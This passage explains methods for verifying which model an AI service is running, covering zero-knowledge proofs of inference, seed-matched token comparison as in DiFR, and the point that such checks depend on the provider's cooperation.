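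Other kinds of proof don't rely on a chip manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, far too slow for a chat. Another approach, which *DiFR* (2025) contrasts with tests that compare distributions, takes less computation. The service and the verifier use the same random seed, so a trusted copy of the model should choose nearly the same tokens. If the model is secret, only the provider or an auditor it has let in can hold that copy. Attestation and these proofs all depend on the provider's cooperation, so a provider that wanted to hide a change would have little reason to offer them unless customers or regulators insisted.
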